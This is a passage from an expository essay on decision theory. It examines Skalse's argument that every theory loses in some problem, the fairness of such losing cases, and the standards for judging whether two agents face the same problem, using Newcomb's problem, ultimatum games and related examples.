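> Write out the next phrase twice, with quotation marks around the second copy: "Write out the next phrase twice, with quotation marks around the second copy:"

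Anyone who obeys the instruction writes it out again in full, including the quotation marks. The text contains only one quoted copy of its first half, plus directions for rebuilding the rest. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 implies that a program in any general-purpose language can obtain its own code in a similar way. So the box-filler's program can assemble a full description of the problem, including its own code, run XDT on it and fill the closed box according to the result.

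The description is finite, but using it may take forever. Suppose a follower of XDT tries to find out what is in the closed box by simulating the box-filler. The simulated box-filler runs XDT on the same problem, which means simulating another box-filler, who runs XDT again. None of these simulations can finish until the one inside it does.

Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* noticed a similar regress in Omega's announcement. Omega always tells the truth and says that it has already simulated an agent in this problem. If the simulated agent hears the same announcement and it is also true for her, there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that. Omega can avoid the regress by announcing that either it has already run the simulation or the listener is in the simulation now. One simulation is then enough, as long as the simulated agent decides without trying to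 run Omega's program herself. Agents that search for proofs about the program can decide this way, and so can the followers of EDT and FDT who reason in a few steps that the open box is better.

A rival who isn't following XDT doesn't face the regress. She can run XDT on the problem, and if it reaches a verdict, she knows what is in the box. Her advantage need not come from computing for longer than XDT's followers, because the winning theory might involve no calculation at all. If XDT permits only the open box, then the rule "take the closed box" wins, however its followers came to adopt it.

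### Theories that never reach a verdict

If XDT runs forever on DP(XDT), a box-filler who waits for its output never fills the boxes, so nobody can set up the problem this way. XDT then avoids losing, but its followers get no advice, so Skalse would not count it as satisfactory.

The same choice between giving no answer and giving a wrong one appears in Turing's proof about the halting problem. A program that predicts whether other programs will stop can avoid mistakes by never answering about the program constructed in the proof to contradict it. The proof also implies that a box-filler has no general test for whether a theory written as a program will reach a verdict in its own problem. She can still build a losing case for any particular theory that she knows will answer.

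A tester loses nothing by giving no answer about a program, but a person facing two boxes will end up with one of them or neither. Suppose she gives XDT an hour to decide and, if it doesn't, takes the open box out of habit. She is in effect following a combined theory, "follow XDT if it decides within an hour; otherwise take the open box", which always produces an answer. The box-filler can run this combined theory in the same hour. If XDT is still running at the end, the combined theory permits only the open box, so the box-filler puts $2,000 in the closed box. A rival who takes the closed box then gets twice as much.

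Limiting only the box-filler to an hour would be less effective. Suppose XDT hasn't permitted the closed box by then, so she puts in the $2,000. If XDT permits it an hour later, a follower with enough time takes the full box and does as well as anyone.

### Predictions that must fail

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, report a related result that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. For example, if an engineer connects a lamp to the algorithm's output so that the lamp always does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, lighting up when the prediction is that it will stay dark, then any prediction the algorithm makes about the lamp is wrong. Wolpert and Benford add that this result does not itself resolve Newcomb's paradox.

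The result is about getting a forecast wrong, while Skalse's argument is about earning less than a rival. The box-filler has to know what XDT permits, so a limit on prediction would help XDT if the agent could see inside the closed box. Any sensible theory would then permit taking the box if she saw $2,000 in it and forbid taking it if she saw that it was empty. But the rule requires the box to be empty if the theory permits taking it and full if the theory forbids taking it. No way of filling the box obeys the rule, so the box-filler fails and the theory doesn't lose. In Skalse's problem the agent can't see inside, so XDT's verdict can't depend on what she would see, and the box-filler can act on the verdict without changing it.

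### Theories that no program can run

Some theories give definite verdicts that no program can compute. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2001. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, weights them by a prior that favours simple ones, and chooses the act with the highest expected reward. Hoang notes that his theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework assumes that the reward for an act doesn't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to choose that act. The framework also allows only computable environments, which can't contain a box-filler who runs AIXI, because no program can run AIXI exactly.

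AIXI thus escapes because its set of problems leaves out its own losing case. Such exclusions are common because, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) puts it, "a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment". Hoang considers them unrealistic. A real agent is part of the world it acts in, and something else in that world could analyse it and use the analysis against it. Any approximation to AIXI that a computer can run has a losing case.

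The diagonal argument applies again if the environment is made more powerful. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program uses the same device. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a policy that uses this kind of oracle to choose between two acts at each step. At step t, the policy queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list and does the opposite of what that program would probably do. Every deterministic policy that can be computed with the oracle is on the list, so each of them at some step takes an act that this policy is certain to avoid.

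A box-filler with the oracle could use the same trick against deterministic theories that are too hard for an ordinary computer to compute. The trick is less reliable against a theory that randomises. If a program's probability exactly equals the threshold she asks about, the oracle may answer at random, so she can't use it to apply the threshold rule to a theory with p = 0.5.

The argument does not apply when the language used to state the problems cannot express the theory's verdicts. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If a theory's advice depended on the truth of arbitrary arithmetical sentences, a problem stated in the language of arithmetic could not refer to the theory's verdicts in general. A richer language could refer to them, but the theory would then also have to give advice on problems stated in that language.

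A theory also escapes if it gives no definite verdict in its own problem. "Take whichever box holds more money" has no consistent verdict there, because any box it picked would turn out to hold less than the other. The box-filler therefore can't use the rule to decide what to put in the closed box. She can't use "Choose wisely" either, because it is too vague. But someone who tries to follow either rule will still take each box with some probability, and a box-filler who knows that probability can apply the threshold rule to it.

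## Are the losing cases unfair?

A defender of XDT can accept that a losing case is possible but deny that it counts against her theory, by arguing that the case is unfair. Causal decision theorists have long said this about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. Whether such a complaint is justified depends on what determines the payoffs, which differs across four kinds of losing case.

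### Four kinds of losing case

In the crudest cases, the payoff depends on the name of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. They also invent "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose the act that comes first alphabetically. This is bad advice in most problems, but its followers do best if a reliable predictor rewards only them and punishes everyone else. In either case, a follower of another theory can't get the reward by choosing differently.

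The payoff may instead depend on what the agent would do in another problem. Suppose the mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Followers of CDT get the money and followers of FDT don't, whatever they do now. A similar setup can penalize followers of any theory T. Omega gives people a test of rational choice, then offers each of them either $1 or a sealed envelope. The envelope holds $2 if the person answered the test as a follower of T would, and $100 otherwise. Everyone does best to take the envelope, so followers of T end up with $98 less than people who answered differently.

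DP(XDT) pays people for choosing differently from how a fixed procedure would choose in the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares described a simpler case of this kind in a footnote, four years before Skalse's paper. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their example of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of CDT or EDT might win.

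In the remaining kind of case, the agent plays a game against a copy of herself or against someone else who follows her theory. The online post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game like this to build a losing case for any agent.

### The symmetrical ultimatum game

In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Supporters of logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes FDT, expect its followers to do well here. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in an online reference work, a proposer who follows CDT or EDT would simulate an LDT responder, discover that she rejects anything below $9, and offer her $9. It is less clear, according to the entry, what should happen when two LDT followers meet.

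The post makes the game symmetrical. Each player names a positive whole number of dollars at the same time, knowing who the other is. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what she named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Now suppose a follower of LDT plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. She gets $1 if she names $1 and nothing if she names more, so she names $1 and the rock "gets" $9. If another follower of LDT takes the rock's place, the two players are in identical positions and have at most $10 to share, so each gets at most $5 on average. The rock therefore outperforms LDT in the problem "play against a follower of LDT".

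To extend the result to any agent X, the post considers what X does against the $9 rock.

If X always names $1 against the rock, the losing case is a game against X. The rock gets $9 in this game, while a copy of X gets at most $5 on average, by the same symmetry argument.

Now suppose X names more than $1 against the $9 rock with probability e above zero. The losing case is then a game against the $9 rock, where X gets 1 − e dollars on average and a rock with "$1" painted on it gets $1 every time.

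| What X names against the $9 rock | Losing case | X's average | Winner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $1 | Play against X | At most $5 | $9, for the $9 rock |
| More than $1 with probability e | Play against the $9 rock | $1 × (1 − e) | $1, for the $1 rock |

Some commenters answered that a follower of LDT would discourage greedy demands by giving in to them only sometimes. If she names $1 with a probability just below 5/9, the $9 rock averages just under $5, and nobody gains by sending a rock to play for them. But she then averages less than 56 cents against the rock, at least 44 cents less than the $1 rock would get. The post's author pointed out that the proof already covers this policy.

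The game against the $9 rock seems fair, because the number on the rock never changes and anyone who names $1 gets $1. Followers of a theory that never loses in a fair problem must therefore name $1 against the rock, which makes them vulnerable when they play one another.

### Does the opponent care who is playing?

One commenter objected to the game against a follower of LDT because she gives in to demands for $9 from rocks "but not from us". On this view, the payoffs depend on the player's algorithm as well as the player's choice. Another commenter compared the game to one that pays $0 to anyone who has ever used LDT and $100 to everyone else.

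The post's description of the opponent supports this objection. She gives in to a natural rock, but not to an LDT follower who decides to imitate it or to a robot built to name $9 every time, even though the number is the same in all three cases.

The author replied that if a game against a follower of LDT is unfair, followers of LDT are unfair agents. He proposed admitting an agent to the comparison only if playing against that agent is an admissible problem. The proof then applies to every admissible agent, provided the rocks are admissible too. A defender of LDT could reject this rule and exclude only the problem, but then her claim that LDT is best would not cover some games between its own followers, and such games would be common if many people adopted LDT.

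The proof works without an opponent who discriminates in this way. Suppose X predicts the number n that the other player will name, and names 10 − n, whoever the other player is. The rock still gets $9, and two copies of X still average at most $5 each. This X responds only to a forecast of the other player's choice, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

An online discussion, *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, includes a similar game between a human and an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, and can simulate the human completely. The human writes down 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, and the human gets $9 despite having less predictive power. The participant who described the game found this result uncomfortable, but the agent can play the game without asking what theory the human follows.

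### Two definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky gives a similar definition in *Fair problem class* (2017), where payoffs may depend on agents' "choices and policies" but not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but one that pays only people who choose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet is unfair.

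The definition rests on a view about what agents can control. A causal decision theorist may compare Newcomb's problem with the case that rewards alphabetical decision theory, since both seem designed to make a particular theory look good. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people have a say in what they choose, even if they have none in which decision procedure they use. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reason for choosing it.

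They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. They are more cautious in hoping that some theory matches or beats every rival in fair problems, which depends on someone making the notion of fairness precise.

They support FDT with worked examples. In one, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that he will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once threatened, so she threatens them and they lose $1,000. A follower of FDT would refuse, so a perfect predictor never threatens him. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people who would refuse, their average loss is $1,000,000 times the probability of that mistake, which is less than the $1,000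 payment if the probability is below 0.1 percent.

The blackmail case also shows why Yudkowsky's definition mentions policies. The follower of FDT benefits from what he would do if threatened, even if he never is. But examples like this can't establish that FDT never loses in a fair problem, and DP(FDT) is a counterexample unless that problem is unfair.

Sjölander offers a more exact condition, though he presents it as an assumption for his theorems about optimal theories and not as a definition of fairness. Let U(a, d) be the payoff an agent would get if outside interventions set her act to a and her decision theory to d. The condition is

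U(a, d) = U(a) for all a and d.

If the act stays the same, changing the theory doesn't change the payoff. This condition would fail if, for example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy whatever they chose.

Newcomb's problem can also violate the condition. Sjölander supposes that the predictor might observe eye movements, body language or neural activity, which the agent's theory could influence. Changing the theory could then change the forecast and therefore the contents of the opaque box. If the forecast is always right, a follower of CDT who somehow ended up taking one box would find it empty, while a follower of EDT who takes one box gets $1,000,000. If the predictor used only facts that the theory can't influence, such as the agent's age, the condition would hold.

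The table applies both definitions to the four kinds of losing case and to Newcomb's problem. The ultimatum game has two rows because the answer depends on how the opponent behaves.

| Problem | Fair by Yudkowsky and Soares' definition? | Meets Sjölander's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 for following EDT | No | No |
| $1,000,000 for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | No | No |
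| DP(XDT) | Yes, on a plain reading | Yes |
| Ultimatum game against a copy that gives in only to natural rocks | No | No |
| Ultimatum game against a copy that responds only to the predicted number | Yes, on a plain reading | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No, if the theory affects the forecast |

The game against a copy that responds only to the predicted number fails Sjölander's condition for the same reason as Newcomb's problem. Suppose two copies of X settle on $5 each. If an outsider made one of them name $9 after the other had predicted $5, the numbers would add up to $14 and that copy would get nothing. The rock gets $9 when it names $9, because its opponent predicted that number. The payoff for naming $9 therefore depends on whether the opponent expected it.

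### Where does a problem end?

Whether it is fair to pay people for their conduct elsewhere depends on where one problem stops and another begins. Suppose the people the mind reader assesses will also face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, and they know about both from the start. If the gift and the boxes form a single problem, the gift depends on behaviour within that problem and is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares' definition. Two-boxing then brings a follower of FDT $1,000,000 from the mind reader and an average of $11,000 from the boxes, while one-boxing brings her an average of $990,000 from the boxes and no gift. She therefore takes both boxes and does as well as a follower of CDT. She loses only if the mind reader judges her by a separate Newcomb's problem in which no such gift is at stake.

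Many ordinary decisions also depend on how someone acts in other situations. A lender looks at how an applicant repaid earlier loans, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate only with people who don't let others exploit them. Excluding all such problems would leave out much of what makes a reputation valuable. The definition must either distinguish these cases from the mind reader's gift or exclude them too.

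Even Newcomb's problem is unfair in some versions. In Nozick's original, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will toss a coin to decide. Someone who takes one box because her coin landed heads gets nothing, while someone who takes it after reflection gets a million dollars. The payoff therefore depends partly on how the agent reached her decision. Later versions usually omit this rule.

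In DP(CDT), whatever credence a follower of CDT has about the closed box leads her to a choice that proves the credence wrong. If a fair problem must allow accurate beliefs, and accurate beliefs must match the contents of the box, then DP(CDT) is unfair to CDT. But this reading doesn't help FDT, since a follower of FDT can correctly believe that the closed box in DP(FDT) is full and still leave it behind. It would also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares' case against CDT. They criticize CDT because its followers do badly in a version of Death in Damascus where Death predicts perfectly and fleeing costs $1,000. A follower of FDT stays and saves the $1,000, but a follower of CDT can't settle on a stable belief about where she will go, so by the same standard this problem would be unfair too.

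### Why DP(XDT) passes

Skalse argues that calling DP(XDT) unfair requires some principle to support the claim. The problem can be won, because one available act yields more than the act XDT recommends. It doesn't reward or punish people for the theory they follow, since the box-filler need not know which theory that is. The outcome depends only on what the chooser does.

Suppose XDT permits only the open box. Then, in Sjölander's notation, U(open, d) = $1,000 and U(closed, d) = $2,000 for every theory d, including XDT. What XDT permits is a fixed fact about the surroundings, like the weather in the umbrella case.

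A defender of CDT can complain that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem do better only because the predictor gives them better options. Skalse notes that this complaint does not apply to DP(XDT), because every chooser there faces the same boxes with the same contents.

A defender of FDT would instead complain that, in DP(FDT), the contents of the closed box would be different if an FDT follower's decision procedure had a different output, but not if a CDT follower's did. The next table shows what each would get, on average, if we suppose a different output in the way FDT does.

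| Problem and output | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, "one box" | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, "two boxes" | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| DP(FDT), "open" | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| DP(FDT), "closed" | $0 | $2,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, both agents get the same amount for the same output, but in DP(FDT) they get different amounts for the output "closed". If fairness means that agents who give the same output get the same payoff, Newcomb's problem is fair and DP(FDT) is not. Under Sjölander's condition, DP(FDT) is fair and Newcomb's problem is not.

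### Can a principle exclude DP(XDT)?

The simplest proposal is to exclude any problem whose description names a decision theory. But the box-filler could describe her calculation without naming the theory, or use a program without knowing that it gives the same answers as XDT. The ban would also exclude problems that are fair even though they mention a theory. For example, if a friend who follows FDT is waiting at one of two cafés, someone who wants to meet her does best to work out where FDT would send her.

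A stricter rule would exclude every problem in which someone else runs the agent's own decision procedure. It would exclude DP(XDT) for followers of XDT, but also Newcomb's problem if the predictor simulates the agent. It would also exclude the prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason the same way, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT. In that dilemma, two followers of FDT get $1,000,000 each by cooperating, while two followers of CDT get $1,000 each. A defender of FDT who adopted this rule would lose some of her best evidence against CDT.

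FDT can lose even in a problem that treats the competing theories alike, which may be what fairness requires. In drnickbone's variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega fills box B only if a simulated agent leaves box A behind. Suppose Omega tosses a coin to choose which agent to simulate, a follower of CDT on heads and a follower of FDT on tails. Swapping the names of the two theories leaves the rules unchanged.

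The simulated follower of CDT takes both boxes, so box B is empty after heads. A follower of FDT takes only box B and averages $500,000. If she took both, her simulated counterpart would have done the same, so box B would be empty after tails as well and she would get only $1,000. A follower of CDT takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

A more promising rule counts a problem as fair only if agents that produce the same outputs get the same payoffs. This rule excludes DP(XDT), the coin version and both ultimatum games against a copy, but keeps Newcomb's problem, and it does so by a general principle rather than a list of exceptions. Work in provability logic on "extensional" problems defines a related idea precisely for a restricted class of agents.

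But the rule relies on supposing that a theory's output were different, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of that supposition. A defender of CDT would also say it is the wrong supposition for making decisions, and could propose Sjölander's condition instead. Using the rule to choose the problems therefore settles part of the dispute between FDT and CDT before anyone compares their payoffs. It also makes an unbeaten theory less surprising, because if each output brings the same payoff whoever produces it, a theory that always picks the output with the highest payoff can't lose.

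Yudkowsky and Soares rely on intuition when they call the game against Fiona's copy unfair. They suggest comparing her result with what a CDT agent would get against a copy of itself, but say they don't know a principled way to make such replacements in general.

Supporters of these theories also disagree about cases that don't involve a copy. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* concerns a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor can reliably forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms. Two people who both take one box may get different amounts because one has a more complicated algorithm. One participant had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, including one stated in provability logic. None of them covered this problem, and he had found no suitable class for ordinary computer programs. Another thought the problem looked fair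 as part of a long series, because the predictor could learn from earlier rounds and only the agent's policy would then matter.

A third participant in that discussion called a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. By this standard, DP(XDT) has a good claim to be fair. Suppose a popular guide tells people to hide their jewellery in the freezer. Burglars read it and look in the freezer in every house, without knowing who owns the guide. People who follow the advice lose their jewellery, while people who hide it in a bookcase keep it. A new edition that recommends the bookcase will fail in the same way once the burglars have read it.

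## Do the winner and the loser face the same problem?

When we say that YDT outperforms XDT in a problem P, we are comparing V(YDT, P) with V(XDT, P), and the comparison means little unless P is the same problem for both. A defender of XDT can therefore accept that DP(XDT) is possible, and even fair, but deny that YDT outperforms XDT there, because followers of the two theories face different problems even though they stand in front of the same boxes. Skalse thinks this reply could work, but only with a more precise account of when two people face the same problem.

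### Three standards

Skalse distinguishes three ways two situations can be equivalent. They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and available acts, and each act has the same consequences, with the same utilities. They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before choosing. They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

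People in physically equivalent situations usually observe the same things, and people who observe the same things usually assign the same probabilities. Two walkers under the same sky are in physically equivalent situations, but they are not experientially equivalent if only one has seen the forecast. If both have seen it but one trusts forecasters less, they are experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent.

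In DP(EDT), a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT are in physically equivalent situations, because the closed box holds $2,000 whichever of them is choosing. Their situations are also experientially equivalent, since they hear the same rules and see the same two boxes. But if each knows which theory she follows, they can assign different probabilities to the closed box being full, given that she takes it. For the follower of EDT, this probability is 0, because taking the box would mean that EDT permits it. For a follower of CDT who has worked out that EDT forbids taking the box, it is 1, since her own choice is no evidence about what EDT permits. If the same problem requires the same probabilities, the two face different problems, and DP(EDT) does not show that CDT outperforms EDT.

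This defence only covers people who know which theory they follow. Two people might never have heard of decision theory, even though one of them always chooses as EDT recommends. Neither can work out what EDT permits, and both think the closed box has a 30 percent chance of being full, whichever box they take. The closed box is then worth $600 to them, so EDT permits only the open one. A box-filler who applies EDT to those beliefs puts $2,000 in the closed box. The unwitting follower of EDT gets $1,000, and the other person gets $2,000 if she takes the closed box, although she thought it was the worse bet. The two people meet all three standards, and EDT is still outperformed.

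### What the epistemic standard costs

Read literally, the epistemic standard would rule out almost every comparison between theories. Someone who knows she follows EDT is certain of "I follow EDT", while someone who knows she follows CDT is certain that she does not, so the two would face different problems even when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The standard is usable only if it is limited to propositions that bear on the payoffs, such as whether it will rain or whether a box is full.

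Even this narrower standard excludes some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Skalse points out that people who know their own theory can predict their own choice and infer what is probably in the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a follower of EDT who expects to take one box gives the million a probability of 0.99, while a follower of CDT who expects to take both gives it 0.01. By this standard they face different problems, so the one-boxer's larger winnings do not count against CDT. The comparison could still count if neither could predict her own choice. Skalse notes that people may find it undesirable to exclude the comparison, and this would be especially unwelcome to a defender of FDT who relies on Newcomb's problem as evidence.

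A still weaker standard would require only that both agents have the same probabilities for each state *given each act*. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer and the two-boxer agree that the million is 99 percent likely to be there if they take one box and 1 percent likely if they take both. In DP(EDT), the two agents disagree about the closed box even given the same act. This standard therefore keeps Newcomb's problem and excludes DP(EDT), as a defender of EDT would want.

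In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a character called Erica defend a similar view after she takes one box in a game like Newcomb's. She holds that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If they do, she says, each option has the same expected return for both, so she will always do at least as well as her rival on average. She's right, because she follows EDT by choosing the option with the highest expected return, calculated from those same conditional probabilities. But then her standard guarantees that EDT is never outperformed, so her winnings are not independent evidence for EDT.

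In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz makes this complaint about Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and compares only people with the same information. Schwarz uses a betting case from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Followers of EDT bet on the Red Sox whatever they hear, and followers of CDT bet on the Yankees.

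| | Predictor says "win" | Predictor says "lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees (CDT) | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox (EDT) | $2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

Among people who have heard the same announcement, followers of EDT are always $1 ahead. Over all games, they are $1.40 behind on average, because they hear "lose" nine times out of ten. Ahmed would say that the relevant comparison is in the "win" and "lose" columns. Someone who wants to know which bettors end up with more money overall will look at the last column. The description of the case doesn't settle which comparison is the right one to make.

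The experiential standard gives the same verdict as Ahmed's here, since people who hear different announcements have observed different things. The standard also matters when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. In this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes. Followers of FDT would leave it, so they almost always see the million. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, so they almost always see an empty box. FDT's followers do far better among everyone who enters the game, but among people who see two full boxes, those who take both end up $1,000 ahead. Gallow's Erica, who saw an empty box in an earlier game of this kind, refuses to compare herself with Fred, a richer player, because he had seen the million and she hadn't.

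### Same set-up or same box contents?

Skalse counts two situations as physically equivalent if they match in what can happen and in what each act would lead to. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem meet this definition, because the same rules apply to both and the opaque box can be full or empty for either. But if the predictor is 99 percent accurate, the box is full for 99 percent of one-boxers and empty for 99 percent of two-boxers.

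Schwarz shows why a shared set-up may not be enough for a fair comparison. He imagines hosting a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Every guest chooses a dish from the menu in front of them, but comparing their dinners would not reveal who chose better. He prefers to hold fixed every relevant fact outside the agent's control, which in Newcomb's problem includes the contents of the opaque box. Two-boxers then get $1,000 more than one-boxers, whether the box is full or empty.

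One-boxers and two-boxers describe the options differently. Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand. Two-boxers like him think that nobody is choosing whether to have the million, since it is either already theirs or out of reach.

Equalising the contents has its own drawback, which Gallow shows through an argument between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Their predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so over many rounds Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe replies that a fair comparison would put them both in the same series of rounds. In the series Chloe can expect, the million is there 10 percent of the time, so a one-boxer would average $100,000, which is $1,000 less than Chloe. In the series Erica can expect, it is there 90 percent of the time, so a two-boxer would average $901,000, which is $1,000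 more than Erica.

Erica objects that these comparisons change how predictable the players are. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each choice, a player who always takes both boxes will find the million in only 10 percent of rounds. If a one-boxer faced the same series of boxes, the predictor would be wrong about that player 90 percent of the time. So a comparison can give the two players the same box contents or an equally accurate predictor, but not both.

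DP(XDT) does not force that choice. The boxes' contents depend only on what XDT permits, so followers of XDT and YDT can face identical boxes without either becoming harder to predict. Anyone who thinks the problem is the same when the contents are the same, as many causal decision theorists do, must therefore accept that DP(CDT) is the same problem for followers of CDT and for their rivals.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, also requires that the people being compared have equal opportunities. His test is whether their winnings reflect systematic differences in *circumstance*, meaning all the facts about whether and how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. In one example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for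 free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. Both groups find the check equally often, so Wells is willing to call the second group irrational.

Wells then adds a predictor and a light to the coin toss, and argues that followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. *Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere* denies that he has described a problem in which this happens. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though typically with better opportunities. It also offers another case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and do worse. Skalse's method provides simpler cases for both sides. In DP(EDT), a follower of CDT who works out what EDT permits gets $1,000 more than a follower of EDT from identical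 boxes, and a follower of EDT can gain the same advantage over a follower of CDT in DP(CDT).

### Comparing each theory in its own version

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a fourth standard in their footnote about Fiona, who follows FDT and loses to anyone who acts differently from her copy. Carl, who follows CDT, might win the game "act differently from Fiona", but they think the fair comparison is between Fiona's result in that game and Carl's result in "act differently from Carl".

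For Skalse's boxes, this means comparing XDT in DP(XDT) with YDT in DP(YDT). Suppose each theory permits only the open box in its own problem, as EDT and FDT do, and the closed box in the other's.

| | DP(XDT) | DP(YDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of XDT | **$1,000** | $2,000 |
| Follower of YDT | $2,000 | **$1,000** |

Skalse compares the figures within a column, and XDT loses by $1,000 in the column for DP(XDT). If we compare the bold figures instead, as the standard in the footnote requires, the two theories tie. A theory that always takes the closed box would still lose, because it gets nothing in its own problem. But EDT and FDT never lose these comparisons, because under Skalse's rule nobody can get more than $1,000 in their own theory's problem.

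The tie depends on the box-filler's rule. Under the threshold rule for mixed choices, a theory earns most in its own problem if it takes the closed box with a probability just below one half, but there is always a higher probability that is still below one half. Every theory therefore has a rival that earns more in the rival's version of the problem than the theory earns in its own. These losses can be arbitrarily small, whereas the loss is at least $500 when both theories face the same boxes.

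In other cases the standard reverses the ranking instead of producing a tie. In drnickbone's variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates a follower of TDT, and a follower of TDT earns $1,000 less than a follower of CDT. If Omega instead simulates a follower of each chooser's own theory, the variant turns back into Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so the follower of TDT still gets $1,000,000 but the follower of CDT now gets only $1,000.

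Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Procreation that can be altered in the same way. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. A follower of FDT therefore has the child and is miserable, while a follower of CDT remains childless and has a better life. A defender of FDT can rewrite the case so that the father followed whatever theory his daughter follows. The follower of CDT would then probably not exist, which by the stated preferences is worse than being miserable.

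Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, and they leave open whether a match always exists. The choice of match can make a large difference. In the coin version of drnickbone's problem, Omega simulates a follower of CDT on heads and a follower of FDT on tails, and a follower of FDT averages $500,000.

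One way to find the matching problem for CDT is to swap the two names. Omega then simulates FDT on heads and CDT on tails, which changes nothing important. A follower of CDT still averages $501,000, and FDT loses by $1,000. Another way is to replace FDT with CDT and change nothing else. Omega then simulates a follower of CDT whichever way the coin lands, so box B is always empty and the follower of CDT gets $1,000. FDT wins by $499,000. Both translations give each theory a problem about itself, and the footnote offers no reason to prefer either.

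There are also problems that should not be translated to fit the chooser's theory. If the chooser is trying to meet a friend at one of two cafés, changing the friend's theory to match the chooser's would only change where the friend is waiting. And if a mind reader pays only followers of EDT, translating the problem for each theory means that everyone gets paid, so the unfairness disappears along with the original problem.

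### The standards side by side

The table applies these standards to Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent predictor and to DP(XDT), where XDT permits only the open box and YDT only the closed one. It assumes that each agent knows its own theory and can predict its own choice. The physical standard has two rows because Skalse's definition requires only the same set-up.

| What has to be the same | DP(XDT) | Newcomb's problem |
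|---|---|---|
| Physical: the set-up | Same problem; YDT ahead by $1,000 | Same problem; one-boxers ahead by $979,000 on average |
| Physical: the set-up and the box contents | Same problem; YDT ahead by $1,000 | Usually different; two-boxers ahead by $1,000 where the contents match |
| Experiential: what the agents observe | Same problem; YDT ahead by $1,000 | Same problem; one-boxers ahead by $979,000 on average |
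| Epistemic: all probabilities about the boxes | Different problems | Different problems |
| Relative: each theory in its own version | XDT ties with YDT if each takes the open box in its own version | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 on average |

The last standard does not change Newcomb's problem, because the predictor already forecasts whoever is choosing. This makes it the most convenient standard for a defender of FDT, since FDT keeps its large win over CDT and its loss in DP(FDT) becomes a tie. But the standard requires the translation that Yudkowsky and Soares could not supply.

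### What would make a standard less arbitrary?

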